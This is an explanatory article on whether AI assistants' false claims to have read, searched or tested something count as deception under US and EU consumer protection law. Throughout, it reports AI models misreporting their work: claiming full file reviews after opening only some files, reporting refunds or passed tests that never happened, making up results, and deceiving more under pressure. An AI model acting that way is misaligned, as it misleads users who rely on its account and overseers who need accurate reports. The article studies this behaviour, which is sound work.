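# False implied claims of verification by AI assistants under consumer protection law

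## AI assistants, their records and the law on deception

AI assistants are software products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer requests written in ordinary language. People use them to review contracts, compare prices, check code and look things up. The answers often include an account of the work done, such as reading a file, searching the web or running tests, and that account is sometimes false. A verification claim is a statement or implication that an assistant read, inspected, tested or checked something. A false one matters because it gives the user a reason to skip a check they might otherwise have made.

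Consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers. In the United States, the main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the states and the European Union have similar rules. Cases under these laws usually involve an advertisement or sales pitch that someone at the company composed. An AI assistant's verification claim instead comes from the product itself while the customer is using it, in words that nobody at the company wrote or saw beforehand. Whether the law on deception covers such a claim depends partly on how assistants work, particularly on what record exists of the assistant's actions.

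### How an assistant produces an answer

Every AI assistant contains a language model, a program that writes text a small piece at a time, each based on the text before it. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the assistant, which is the whole system a user deals with, including its interface and settings, from the model, which is only the part that generates the responses. The distinction matters because a model on its own can only write text. It cannot open a file or visit a web page.

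For that it needs a tool call, which is a request by the model to outside software. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with the form of input each one takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured block with the tool's name and the details of the request, such as a command to open a document at certain pages. The model's turn then ends. Ordinary software reads the block, runs the operation and sends the result back in a new request, so the text of those pages becomes part of the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no further tool call. That output is usually the finished answer, though the model may also have reached a length limit or refused.

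The software around the model can record every call and result in an action log as they pass through. The model supplies the requests in the log, and the software supplies everything else, including whether an operation ran and what it returned. The log is therefore evidence of the assistant's work that does not rely on the model's own description.

A log entry for page 12 of a document establishes that the text of that page reached the model, but not how well the model used it. Some applications place the whole document in the model's input at the start, so there is no tool call to log. Anyone who wants to know what the model received must then look at the input itself.

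An AI assistant's answer may involve two companies, the developer that makes the model and the deployer that offers it to users in a product or service. Anthropic is both when it offers its own Claude app, but if a property website builds a lease helper on Claude, the website is the deployer and Anthropic is only the developer. Where a tool runs determines which company holds the action log. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use involves tools that the application's builders define and run, and the record of that use begins with the deployer. Anthropic's servers run web searches, fetch web pages and execute code in a sandbox, and the response to the deployer includes blocks that show what ran and what came back. The deployer can therefore usually get the record in either case, and it decides whether to keep it or show any of it to the user.

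The deployer's software can also make an honest result misleading. Anthropic limits the number of rounds that its servers will run for one request. If the model is still searching when it reaches the limit, the response includes a marker showing that the turn is paused and the work is incomplete. The application is supposed to send the conversation back so that the model can continue. An application that ignored the marker and displayed the text it had received would present an incomplete search as complete, through no fault of the model.

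### "I checked" as text and as a report

An AI model may write "I checked the file" after it has requested the file and the software has opened it, in which case the sentence reports an event in the log. The model may also write this when no such event occurred, because similar text often follows a request to check something. Tian Pan, a software engineer, suggests in a blog post, *The Verification Step Your Agent Pretended to Perform*, that anyone who finds "verified X" in a system's records should find out whether the model or the software that ran the check wrote it. If the records contain only the model's outputs, readers can't tell whether the check happened. Chat users can't tell either, unless the deployer displays the tool calls next to the answer.

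The second kind can arise from how the software runs the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. Each model was supposed to write an action, receive the result, and only then write a line beginning "Final Answer", but nothing made it stop after the action. A model could request the weather in some city and then, without waiting for the result, write a final answer with a temperature in it. The software gave priority to the final answer and closed the session, so the request never ran and the model had made up the temperature. Gurram attributes most of the invented results to this feature of the set-up and limits the findings to it. A loop like the one in Anthropic's guide, where the model's turn ends at the tool call, prevents this particular failure.

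The same experiment offers some evidence that the two kinds are hard to tell apart. Three annotators marked 100 runs as correct or incorrect, using only a short description of each task. Like ordinary users, they had no list of the true values. The majority marked eight runs "correct" even though the model had executed no tool and had only described a plausible result.

Sometimes the assistant has no tools. O'Brien and colleagues studied logs from a free chat service that ran from April 2023 to May 2024 and passed only text to the model. The assistant could not browse the web, receive uploaded files or run code. Users still pasted in web addresses and told it to fetch data from them. Sometimes it refused, sometimes it answered with qualifications, and sometimes it answered as if it had fetched the data, which the researchers call "fabricated compliance".

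Most current assistants do have these tools, so that mismatch is less common than it was, but an assistant that has a tool may not use it fully. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) gave models working access to every file in a review and compared their final responses with the record of tool calls. It counts a response as overclaiming when it reports work that the record shows the model did not do. This differs from hallucination, which is false content about the world or the model's input and can be caught only by someone who knows the facts. An overclaim can be identified by comparing the response with the log, without any theory about what the model intended.

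### The law on deception in outline

Section 5 (*Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*, govinfo) makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency that protects competition and consumers, enforces it. The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative tribunal or in a federal court, and it lists injunctions, restitution and, in some instances, civil penalties among the relief it may seek. Its consumer protection staff investigate by issuing civil investigative demands (FTC, 2025), which are compulsory requests for evidence and could cover a company's action logs. A misled user cannot sue under section 5, because private litigants cannot enforce the Act, according to the legal reference text *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*.

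State law fills that gap unevenly. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), a survey for the non-profit National Consumer Law Center, reports that every state has a statute against deceptive practices in consumer transactions and lets consumers sue under it, but that the protection varied widely. Court decisions in Michigan and Rhode Island had left their statutes covering almost no consumer transactions. Seven states, including New York and Washington, required consumers to prove that the business cheated people regularly or that its practice affected consumers at large, which would be hard for someone with a single bad answer from a chatbot. States also differed on whether their statutes covered conduct after the sale, which matters here because an assistant's answers nearly always come after the user has signed up. The survey dates from March 2018, so some of these rules may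 have changed.

In Europe the corresponding law is the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It governs how traders, who act for business purposes, deal with consumers, who do not. It therefore does not cover a programmer who uses an assistant at work. Timing is less of a difficulty than in some American states, because the European Commission describes the Directive as covering practices before, during and after a transaction. The Commission's overview also lists amendments that took effect as recently as September 2026. National authorities and courts enforce the Directive.

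Under the Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information, or deceives by its overall presentation, about a matter such as the product's main characteristics, and if it would probably lead an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. These decisions include buying, paying for and keeping a product. For an AI assistant, the clearest example is a user's decision to keep subscribing. If the assistant's answer was about another contract or purchase, the user's decision about that contract or purchase is harder to fit into the definition, because the decision must relate to the trader's product.

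Two of the Directive's procedural rules matter for verification claims. Member states must let courts or authorities order a trader to stop a misleading practice without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. Courts or authorities must also be able to demand evidence that a factual claim is accurate, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader provides no evidence or too little. For a claim such as "I reviewed the whole file", the action log is the obvious evidence, and a deployer that has deleted it might have little else to produce.

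American and European law work from much the same idea. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, sets the "reasonable consumer" of US law beside the "average consumer" of the Directive and observes that both systems forbid deception while expecting buyers to look after their own interests to some extent. The American version has a standard formula. The FTC (1983) set it out in a letter to Congress, its Policy Statement on Deception, and it has three elements:

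1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
2. The consumer in question is one who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision about a product or service.

The same letter lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices that earlier cases had found deceptive. This is some evidence that the formula applies beyond advertising, to a company that takes on a job and does not do it.

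### A lease and three answers

An invented case puts these pieces together. A tenant wants to move out before the end of the rental term. She uploads her lease, which is 40 pages long, to an AI assistant and asks whether leaving early will cost her a fee. The action log shows that the assistant opened pages 1 to 12 and no others. The fee is on page 31. Suppose that the assistant gives one of three answers:

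- Answer A: "I reviewed the full lease; there is no fee."
- Answer B: "Your lease has no early-termination fee (see clause 14)."
- Answer C: "I read pages 1 to 12 and found no fee there."

Answer A falsely states that there is no fee and that the assistant reviewed the full lease. The second claim would be false even if page 31 were blank, although the tenant would then have lost nothing by believing it. Answer B is also wrong about the fee. It does not mention reading or reviewing the lease, but it cites clause 14, and a tenant might well infer from this that the assistant had gone through the document. Answer C matches the log. It leaves the tenant's question open but tells her that there are 28 more pages to check.

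The tenant has the lease and could read it herself, and the law expects buyers to make that sort of check up to a point. But she presumably turned to the assistant to avoid reading 40 pages.

The assistant is not a legal person, so if any of these answers breaks the law, a company is liable. The deployer offered the service to the tenant and may have advertised it as a way to understand a lease. The developer made the model that wrote the sentence. The model may have requested only the first 12 pages, or it may have requested the whole document and received only those pages because the deployer's software cut the rest without notice. The tenant would see the same answer in either case. Which of the three answers, if any, is a deceptive representation, and who made that representation?

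## The ways an answer can say that something was checked

A definition of verification claims should cover answers like Answer B in the lease example, which only hints at reading, because otherwise it would miss many false reports of checking. But the definition would be no use if it treated every confident sentence as a report of checking.

A verification claim has two parts: an action, such as reading, inspecting or testing, and the thing the assistant did it to. It concerns the assistant's own work on this occasion and can be true, as in Answer C, where the log supports it. The claim is express if the answer puts the action into words, as A and C do, and implied if the reader has to infer it from wording, detail, citations or layout. Reading the answer next to the user's request shows what it claims, and the action log or the model's input shows whether the claim is true.

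| Form | Example | The claim is false if |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an action | "I read clause 14." | clause 14 never reached the model |
| Report of completeness | "I reviewed the full lease." | some pages never reached the model |
| Citation | "There is no fee (see clause 14)." | the assistant never opened clause 14 |
| Detail | "The deposit rules take up most of page 19." | the assistant never opened page 19 |
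| Layout | A tick beside the word "Fees" | no check for fees took place |
| Silence about a gap | A list of the lease's charges that does not mention the unread pages | the user asked about the whole lease |

Reports of actions and of completeness are express claims, and the other forms are usually implied. Completeness needs its own row because an assistant may have read some of the material and misstated only how much. In one run that Smyth and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 source files and reported that it had read all 221, "not a sample". The review missed a defect that the researchers had planted in one of the 46 unopened files.

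Detail is persuasive because it is hard to get without looking, but a model can make it up. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, discuss a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025. She had sent ChatGPT links to her essays and wanted help choosing among them. It had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram, so she asked whether it was really reading the essays. It replied that it was reading "every word" and singled out a line about each topic. She had written neither line, and ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays. It had taken both topics from her question.

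Pan advises builders who use ticks and "verified" labels to have ordinary code run the check and enter the result in the "verification" field. If the model merely fills in that field itself, the user may see the same green tick.

### From "there is no fee" to "it looked"

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains how listeners get from what someone says to what the person implies, which the philosopher H. P. Grice called an implicature. In one of his examples, a man standing by a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by has not said that the garage is open, but the remark would be pointless if he thought it was shut.

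Grice's explanation is that people in a conversation assume that the other side is cooperating. They expect a speaker to give enough information, to be truthful, to stick to what is relevant and to be clear. He called these expectations maxims. Under truthfulness he included a rule against saying things "for which you lack adequate evidence", and this rule matters most for checking. Applied to the tenant, his pattern of reasoning runs roughly as follows:

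1. The assistant has told her that the lease contains no fee.
2. She has no reason to think that it is ignoring the maxims, so she assumes that it has adequate evidence.
3. Adequate evidence that a 40-page lease contains no fee is the text of all 40 pages.
4. The assistant could have mentioned that it had seen less, and it did not.
5. She concludes that it read the lease.

Her inference that the assistant checked relies mostly on step 3, which depends on what she knows about documents and not on the assistant's words. Step 3 also explains why "no" implies more checking than "yes". An assistant can report a fee on page 31 after reading only that page, but it would have to read the whole document to know that there is no fee.

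An answer can cancel an implicature. For example, "There is no fee in the pages I opened, which were 1 to 12" stops the reasoning at step 4. Grice contrasts a speaker who openly declines to say more with one who quietly breaks a maxim and so may mislead.

The inference is strong when the user has supplied a document and asked for a review. The model cannot have learned this tenant's lease in training, so its evidence about the lease almost certainly came from the file. The tenant also has more reason to expect the review she asked for once the assistant accepts the file and starts reporting on it. Grice makes a similar observation about a stranded driver, who has some expectation that a passer-by will help, but a stronger and more specific one once the passer-by is tinkering under the hood.

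The inference is weak for a general-knowledge question. If the tenant asks whether leases usually charge a fee for leaving early, the assistant may have adequate evidence from its training, and a plain "often, yes" does not suggest that it looked anything up. Questions about today's train fares or a shop's opening hours are an intermediate case. They need a current source, so a definite answer implies a search, but only to a user who knows that the model could not have learned today's fares in training.

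The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* notes that people can express things by not saying something, but that this falls outside Grice's definition, which requires the speaker to say one thing and mean another. A partial list of charges meets that requirement because the list is something said, and the reader supposes from the maxim of giving enough information that nothing important is missing.

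A more serious difficulty is that Grice was writing about people, and in his pattern the speaker intends the listener to draw the conclusion, or is at least willing to let that happen. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing letters in the age of Grice*, argues that inferences the speaker did not intend are not implicatures. On that view, if an assistant has no intentions, Answer B carries no implicature, however natural the tenant's reasoning was. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters for machines. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out the worry that even a plain assertion requires an intention, and the reply that a model's sentence may convey information in fundamentally the same way as a person's. Stone and Stojnić hold that chatbot text has its ordinary meaning whether or not the chatbot meant it.

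Defining an implied verification claim does not require settling this, because the definition depends on what the reader infers from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers some support for separating the reader's inference from the speaker's intention, since it distinguishes what a speaker implicates from what a sentence implicates. "Some athletes smoke" implies that not all of them do, whatever a particular speaker had in mind, because English speakers customarily use such sentences that way. Looking only at the reader is risky because readers can infer almost anything. Grice's test is a useful limit, because it recognizes an implicature only if someone could work it out by argument from the words, the context and shared background knowledge. The tenant's five steps pass this test, but she could not produce such steps for the conclusion that a lawyer had approved Answer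 B.

### What a verification claim is not

An answer can contain both a hallucination and a true verification claim. If clause 14 is about parking and the assistant describes it as a ban on pets, the description is a hallucination, but the statement "I read clause 14" may still be true.

How confident an answer sounds is also separate from whether it claims that something was checked. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), people rated explanations by a GPT model from 0 to 10 for assertiveness, which the paper described as clear, decisive language and a high level of confidence. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" would presumably score high, but it contains no claim of verification. "I went through the whole lease and I don't think there's a fee, but I could be wrong" is hesitant, yet it contains an express claim to have read the lease, and the hedge applies only to the fee.

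A marketing claim about capability describes what a product can do, such as "reads contracts of up to 500 pages". It can be true even when the assistant has read only 12 pages of a user's contract. The Guinzburg conversation contains both a capability claim and a verification claim. Before Guinzburg sent anything, ChatGPT told her that it would judge her essays by reading them as an editor would, which was a claim about its abilities and a promise. It later said that it was reading every word, which was a verification claim.

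Assistants also explain their conclusions, and these explanations can be unfaithful, meaning that they leave out what actually drove the answer. Smyth and colleagues distinguish this from overclaiming, which misreports actions. For example, an assistant might say, "I concluded that there is no fee because clause 14 lets you leave on notice." An action log can show whether the model received clause 14, but it cannot show whether the explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at its answer.

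### Defining deception without intent

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a method for auditing AI systems and tries it on deception in conversation. It does not require intent for deception. The auditors first declare a "reference basis", the material they will treat as true, such as documents, tool outputs and records of the system's actions. A system misrepresents something when it conveys a commitment that conflicts with the basis or goes beyond what the basis supports. It can do this by assertion, implicature or selective omission. The commitment must also be material, meaning that correcting it would plausibly change the user's understanding, reliance or decision in more than a trivial way.

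Two of the paper's terms apply directly to verification claims. "False self-presentation", one of the ten criteria for scoring conversations, covers a system's claim to an action, access, capability or piece of prior work that the basis contradicts or does not support. The paper's example is a system that reports running code and passing tests when the transcript shows no code execution. The criterion is broader than verification because it also includes false claims about capability and identity. An audit can identify an "unwarranted support claim" when the basis leaves a question open but the system presents the answer as certain, verified or settled. This second term is not a separate scoring criterion.

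Suppose pages 13 to 40 of the lease were lost in the upload and the auditors don't have them either. They can't determine whether "I have verified that there is no fee" is wrong about the fee, but they can still find that the assistant had no support for the word "verified". False self-presentation includes claims that the basis doesn't support, even if it doesn't contradict them, so gaps in the record count against the system. The European Directive has a similar effect when it lets a court treat a trader's factual claim as inaccurate for lack of evidence.

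Fogliato and colleagues considered limiting deception to deliberate, strategic falsehoods but rejected the idea because a transcript alone does not reveal intent. One alternative is to ask the system. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between AI agents, asked an agent after each interaction whether it had believed its own statements. One analysis of deception included only conversations with a false claim that the agent acknowledged. But the agents' admissions were unreliable. In 2,768 transcripts, an agent admitted to a falsehood where the scoring had found none, but a check of the statements it listed found a verifiable falsehood in only 795 of them. The scoring was not very reliable either. In an audit of 104 transcripts, 23% of its flags were wrong.

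The ASSERT definition of "deception", which includes both lies and mistakes, fits verification claims better than a definition that requires intent, though "misrepresentation" is a fairer word for what it covers. Someone who wants to know whether a model is scheming against its users needs to separate lies from mistakes, but the distinction matters much less to a consumer. The tenant owes the same fee whether the model concealed the unread pages or simply produced a likely sentence, and intent to deceive is not one of the three elements in the FTC's formula.

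Leaving out intent still leaves the boundary unclear. Fogliato and colleagues had two AI models judge the same 120 conversations. The models found similar overall compliance rates, 82% and 80%, but disagreed about 26 of the conversations. At least one model flagged 36 conversations, and both flagged 10 of them. The conversations involved many kinds of deception, so the figures do not measure how well judges would agree on verification claims alone.

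Ignoring implication makes the boundary firmer. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests agents that handle customers' entitlements. Its judging instructions do not count omissions or true statements as false claims. Under that rule, Answer B's citation would pass if clause 14 exists and fits the description. The rule suits a study of clear falsehoods only, but it excludes most of the forms in the table.

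### Hard cases

The only verb of checking in "Looks good" is "looks", which has largely lost that meaning. Stone and Stojnić point out that words of appraisal, such as "stunning", normally express the speaker's own judgment and require acquaintance with the thing judged. By that reasoning, ChatGPT implied that it had read Guinzburg's essay by praising it. "Looks good" is therefore an implied verification claim when it answers a request to review a file, and it is false if the assistant never opened the file. If the assistant opened part of the file, how much the phrase covers depends on the request. "Looks good" may express only approval of the plan when it answers "I'll give notice on 1 March, okay?"

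A real citation to a source that the assistant never opened is harder to classify. Fogliato and colleagues' criterion for fabricated evidence covers invented or misattributed sources and invented "verification status", but not an accurate reference recalled from training. People also cite well-known books from memory, and a reader who sees one mentioned in passing learns that the source supports the point, not that anyone has just consulted it. But if the user asked for a search and the answer ends with a list of links headed "Sources", the natural reading is that the assistant opened them. That claim is false if it did not, even if every link is relevant.

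A model's claim to have rechecked something can be hard to test against the record. A single anecdote, from the forum post *Have others observed models claiming verification or rechecking*, illustrates this. A user asked a model for the mean of five numbers and got a wrong result. Asked to recheck, the model replied that it had done so and that the result was correct. The error came to light only when the user asked for the steps. "Rechecked" makes two claims, since the prefix presupposes an earlier check. If the model used no tool, no log entry can contradict either claim, because any computation happened while the model was generating text. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, and here there may be none. The ASSERT criterion would cover this case, because a recheck with no recomputation anywhere in the transcript is unsupported.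 That seems right, because a user who asks for a recheck wants the calculation done again, and a model can show that by writing out the working.

Some assistants delegate part of a job to sub-agents, which are further runs of a model that report back to the main one. In documentation for Claude Opus 5 quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Suppose that a sub-agent reads 12 pages of the lease but reports reading 40, and the main assistant passes this on. The main assistant may have seen nothing that contradicts the report, so it would pass a test of intent or belief. But the tenant is dealing with one product, whose combined log shows 12 pages. Smyth and colleagues similarly count a file as read if the main agent or any sub-agent read a line unique to it. A careful answer distinguishes what the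 sub-agents reported from what the main assistant checked. In one run, Claude Fable 5 reported that six parallel reviews had covered all the files and that it had then re-verified every major finding itself. The re-verification claim needs its own supporting log entries.

A keyword search puts only the matching lines into the model's input. If the assistant searches the lease for "fee" and page 31 calls the payment a "surrender charge", the search finds nothing. The assistant can then truthfully say "I searched the lease for the word 'fee'", but not "I read the lease". "I checked the lease for fees" is true of the search but likely to suggest a more thorough check. Claude Opus 5 handled this well in another run. It reported that it had read about 100 files in full and run targeted searches on the remaining 120 or so, and it listed what it had searched for. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had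 "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of a program. That was true, but the model had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the model its text. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 mathematical proofs after opening 21.

Smyth and colleagues class the last two reports as omissions rather than express false claims, though other readers might well disagree. Their AI judge assessed each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and its verdict varied on 69. In 43 of those, the verdicts differed on whether the report had claimed full coverage or had merely failed to mention the gap. The judge was much more consistent on whether the report had disclosed the gap at all.

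## How often assistants report checks they did not make

The most direct measurement of overclaiming is OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tasks that Smyth and colleagues gave to twelve models. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the model left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response misled the user, either by claiming a full review (52.8%) or by not mentioning the unread files (27.5%).

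These figures describe coding agents doing long, tedious jobs. Coding agents are assistants that work through a programmer's files and run commands with little supervision. Studies with other designs have produced rates from zero to 100%, largely because they count different things and leave out different cases. None of these percentages is a rate for AI assistants in general.

### The file-review experiment

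Two of the five tasks used text. One was planning a software team's work from 519 documents, and the other was vetting 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The remaining three were code reviews, each covering between 100 and 221 files. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the code reviews. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. The researchers did not break any tools or hide any files. Each proprietary model can take in any one of the collections all at once, so lack of room does not explain why those models left files unread.

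A file counted as "touched" if the model saw at least one line unique to it, even in a search result. Seeing the file name did not count. This rule favours the models, since a model that saw just one line of every file could claim a complete review and still pass. Only 19.3% of runs brought every such line into the model's input.

Software counted the touched files. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the incomplete runs by the statements about coverage in the final response and any saved report. The judge received the list of unread files, so it did not have to work out which files the model had not read. The table gives its verdicts. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40.

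| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 | 90% |
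| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 | 82% |

The models' responses misled in different ways. When Claude Opus 5 left files unread, its response either disclosed this or falsely claimed a full review. Grok-4.6 seldom made that false claim, but most of its responses after incomplete reviews did not mention the unread files. Counting only express verification claims would make Grok-4.6 look like the most honest model in the table by a wide margin, although its responses misled in three-quarters of its incomplete runs.

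Each collection also contained between one and four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off. Models missed 58.2% of the defects in runs where they falsely claimed full coverage, compared with 32.4% in runs where they touched every file. The misses came from incomplete reading rather than from the false claim itself, since models reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and only 1.8% of the others. In runs where models disclosed a gap, they missed even more, 76.8%, but they did tell the user that the review was unfinished.

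In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of sub-agents. Requiring them raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced false claims of full coverage from 34.5% of all runs to 16.3%. But among the runs that were still incomplete, the misleading share rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. False claims fell because the models did more of the work, but the models were no more candid about what they left undone. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models misled no less often than the others when they left files unread.

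The benchmark has several limits. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler ones "did not reliably elicit the behavior". They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The prompts asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, a request most users would not think to make. This gave the models a chance either to disclose a gap or to make a false claim. Without the request, they would probably make fewer express claims and more often say nothing about what they had checked. The judge's verdicts mostly stayed the same when the researchers repeated them, but that does not show that human readers would have agreed. The researchers keep the test files private so that future models cannot train on them, and outsiders need permission to rerun the experiment.

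### Impossible tasks, failed requests and skipped checks

Some researchers give assistants impossible tasks to see whether they admit failure. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 200 such tasks. In one group of tasks, the file-reading tools were broken and returned error messages. On average, the models answered without mentioning the failure 62.5% of the time, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In another group, the requested file was unreadable and a similarly named file was stored beside it. The models answered from the substitute without saying so in 53.6% of cases.

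The most elaborate false reports came when the user asked for a document that did not exist. In 45% of these cases on average, the model wrote the document itself and saved it with no hint that it was made up. GPT-5 also wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic, so its rate was zero. The requested work was impossible in all of these tasks, so the rates describe how models handle failure, not how often users encounter false reports.

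*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on two versions of each task. With routine instructions, the models gave deceptive reports in 2.2% to 23.8% of tasks that involved tools. The second version added a threat, a reward, weak oversight or a conflicting demand, and that range rose to 27% to 81%. In one weak-oversight scenario, a system accepted whatever review status the agent entered. An AI judge also made these assessments, but here the researchers checked it against people, and it agreed with them on 97 of 100 examples.

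Customer service is closer to a consumer's experience. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests. Software checked whether each request had gone through. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations, the agent told the customer that the request had succeeded, for example by saying a refund was on its way when the database had no record of one. Across all failed conversations, the rate of such false reports ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Because most conversations did not fail, the 616 false reports made up about 6% of the total.

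In telecom, only 3% of failures ended with a false report of success. The simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false reports, though Advani warns that one domain with 15 such cases cannot establish this. In a second set of tasks, which involved personal apps and older models such as GPT-4o, the rate was 75.8%, counting only failed runs in which the agent had recorded a verdict on its own work. In both sets, the agent falsely claimed that a task was complete, not that it had checked something. But a customer who is told that a refund has gone through still relies on the agent's account of its own work.

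Advani also asked five AI models to pick out the false successes by reading the conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, apparently because they treated confident closing language as evidence of success. The judge in OverclaimBench had an easier task because it was told which files were unread.

An assistant may also have a way to check and not use it. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave two models small tables of candidates with one relevant entry missing. The instructions defined a missing entry as "unknown, not false" and allowed one tool call that would fill it in. Qwen3-32B skipped the call and still declared a candidate "established" in 33 of 512 responses. Gemma 4 made the call every time. Most of the prompts on which Qwen3-32B failed produced the failure in only one of two attempts, so a user who saw the model check once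 could not rely on it to check the next time.

In a related experiment, 21 of Qwen's answers had no adequate support, and 11 of those were right by luck. A user who judged the assistant by its results would have noticed fewer than half of the skipped checks. The tasks were artificial and involved only two models, so the study does not show how common this is in real products.

### Real coding sessions

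Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from programmers who had made their logs public. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved the agent misreporting its own work. Typically it claimed that tests had passed or an upload had succeeded, and the user's next message showed otherwise.

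That figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions. The study counts an overclaim only if the user discovers it and says so in the chat. Users soon notice a failed upload, but they may never discover that "I read every file" was false, so the study probably undercounts false claims of reading more than false claims of success.

Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but the share that concerned misreporting grew. Some of that growth may have occurred because command-line sessions became more common late in the period. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents and 20.36% of those with agents built into a code editor. The increase was not statistically significant within either group.

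### What developers report about their own models

In April 2025, the research group Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues cite this as a case of a model claiming actions it never took. OpenAI later discussed o3's false claims about its own actions in its system card for GPT-5, the report it published on how it tested that model.

More recent system cards have named categories for this behaviour. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a score for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. Both companies therefore know that their models do this, whatever the legal weight of that knowledge.

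OpenAI's rates are far lower than those from OverclaimBench. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a chart in the card that shows rates of misbehaviour on real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. The highest rate is about a quarter of one percent, so any form of overclaiming on the chart occurred at most that often. OpenAI acknowledged that these rates were higher than in previous deployments. In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models falsely claimed full coverage in 106 of 300 runs, or 35%. The two results are compatible because few everyday coding tasks require an agent to read hundreds of files, and a count of detected misbehaviour leaves out whatever the detector misses.

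Newer models can be less honest than older ones. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows some system prompts, a deployer's standing instructions, to assert things it knows to be false. In such cases, the false statement would originate with the deployer.

### Ordinary consumer chat

There is little evidence about ordinary consumer chat. None of the studies above measures how often assistants report checks they did not make when people upload a lease or a medical bill to a chat app and ask a question about it. The chat logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied came from ordinary use, but that service had no tools. OpenAI lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and of these three, researchers have studied coding the most.

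Developers are better placed to find out how often this happens. For its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI used simulated ChatGPT traffic to forecast misbehaviour. With GPT-6 Astra, it extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use that involves tools. A company that does this could also count how often its assistant tells customers it has checked something when it hasn't.

Reading the tenant's 40-page lease is a far smaller job than reading 519 documents, and simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims in OverclaimBench. Some apps also put the full text of a short document into the model's input, so no pages go unread. The rate of false claims for a single lease is therefore probably well below the rates for coding agents. But the tenant is less likely to catch a false claim than a programmer, who can run the program and see it fail. She might learn about the fee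 only when the landlord asks for it.

### Why assistants overclaim

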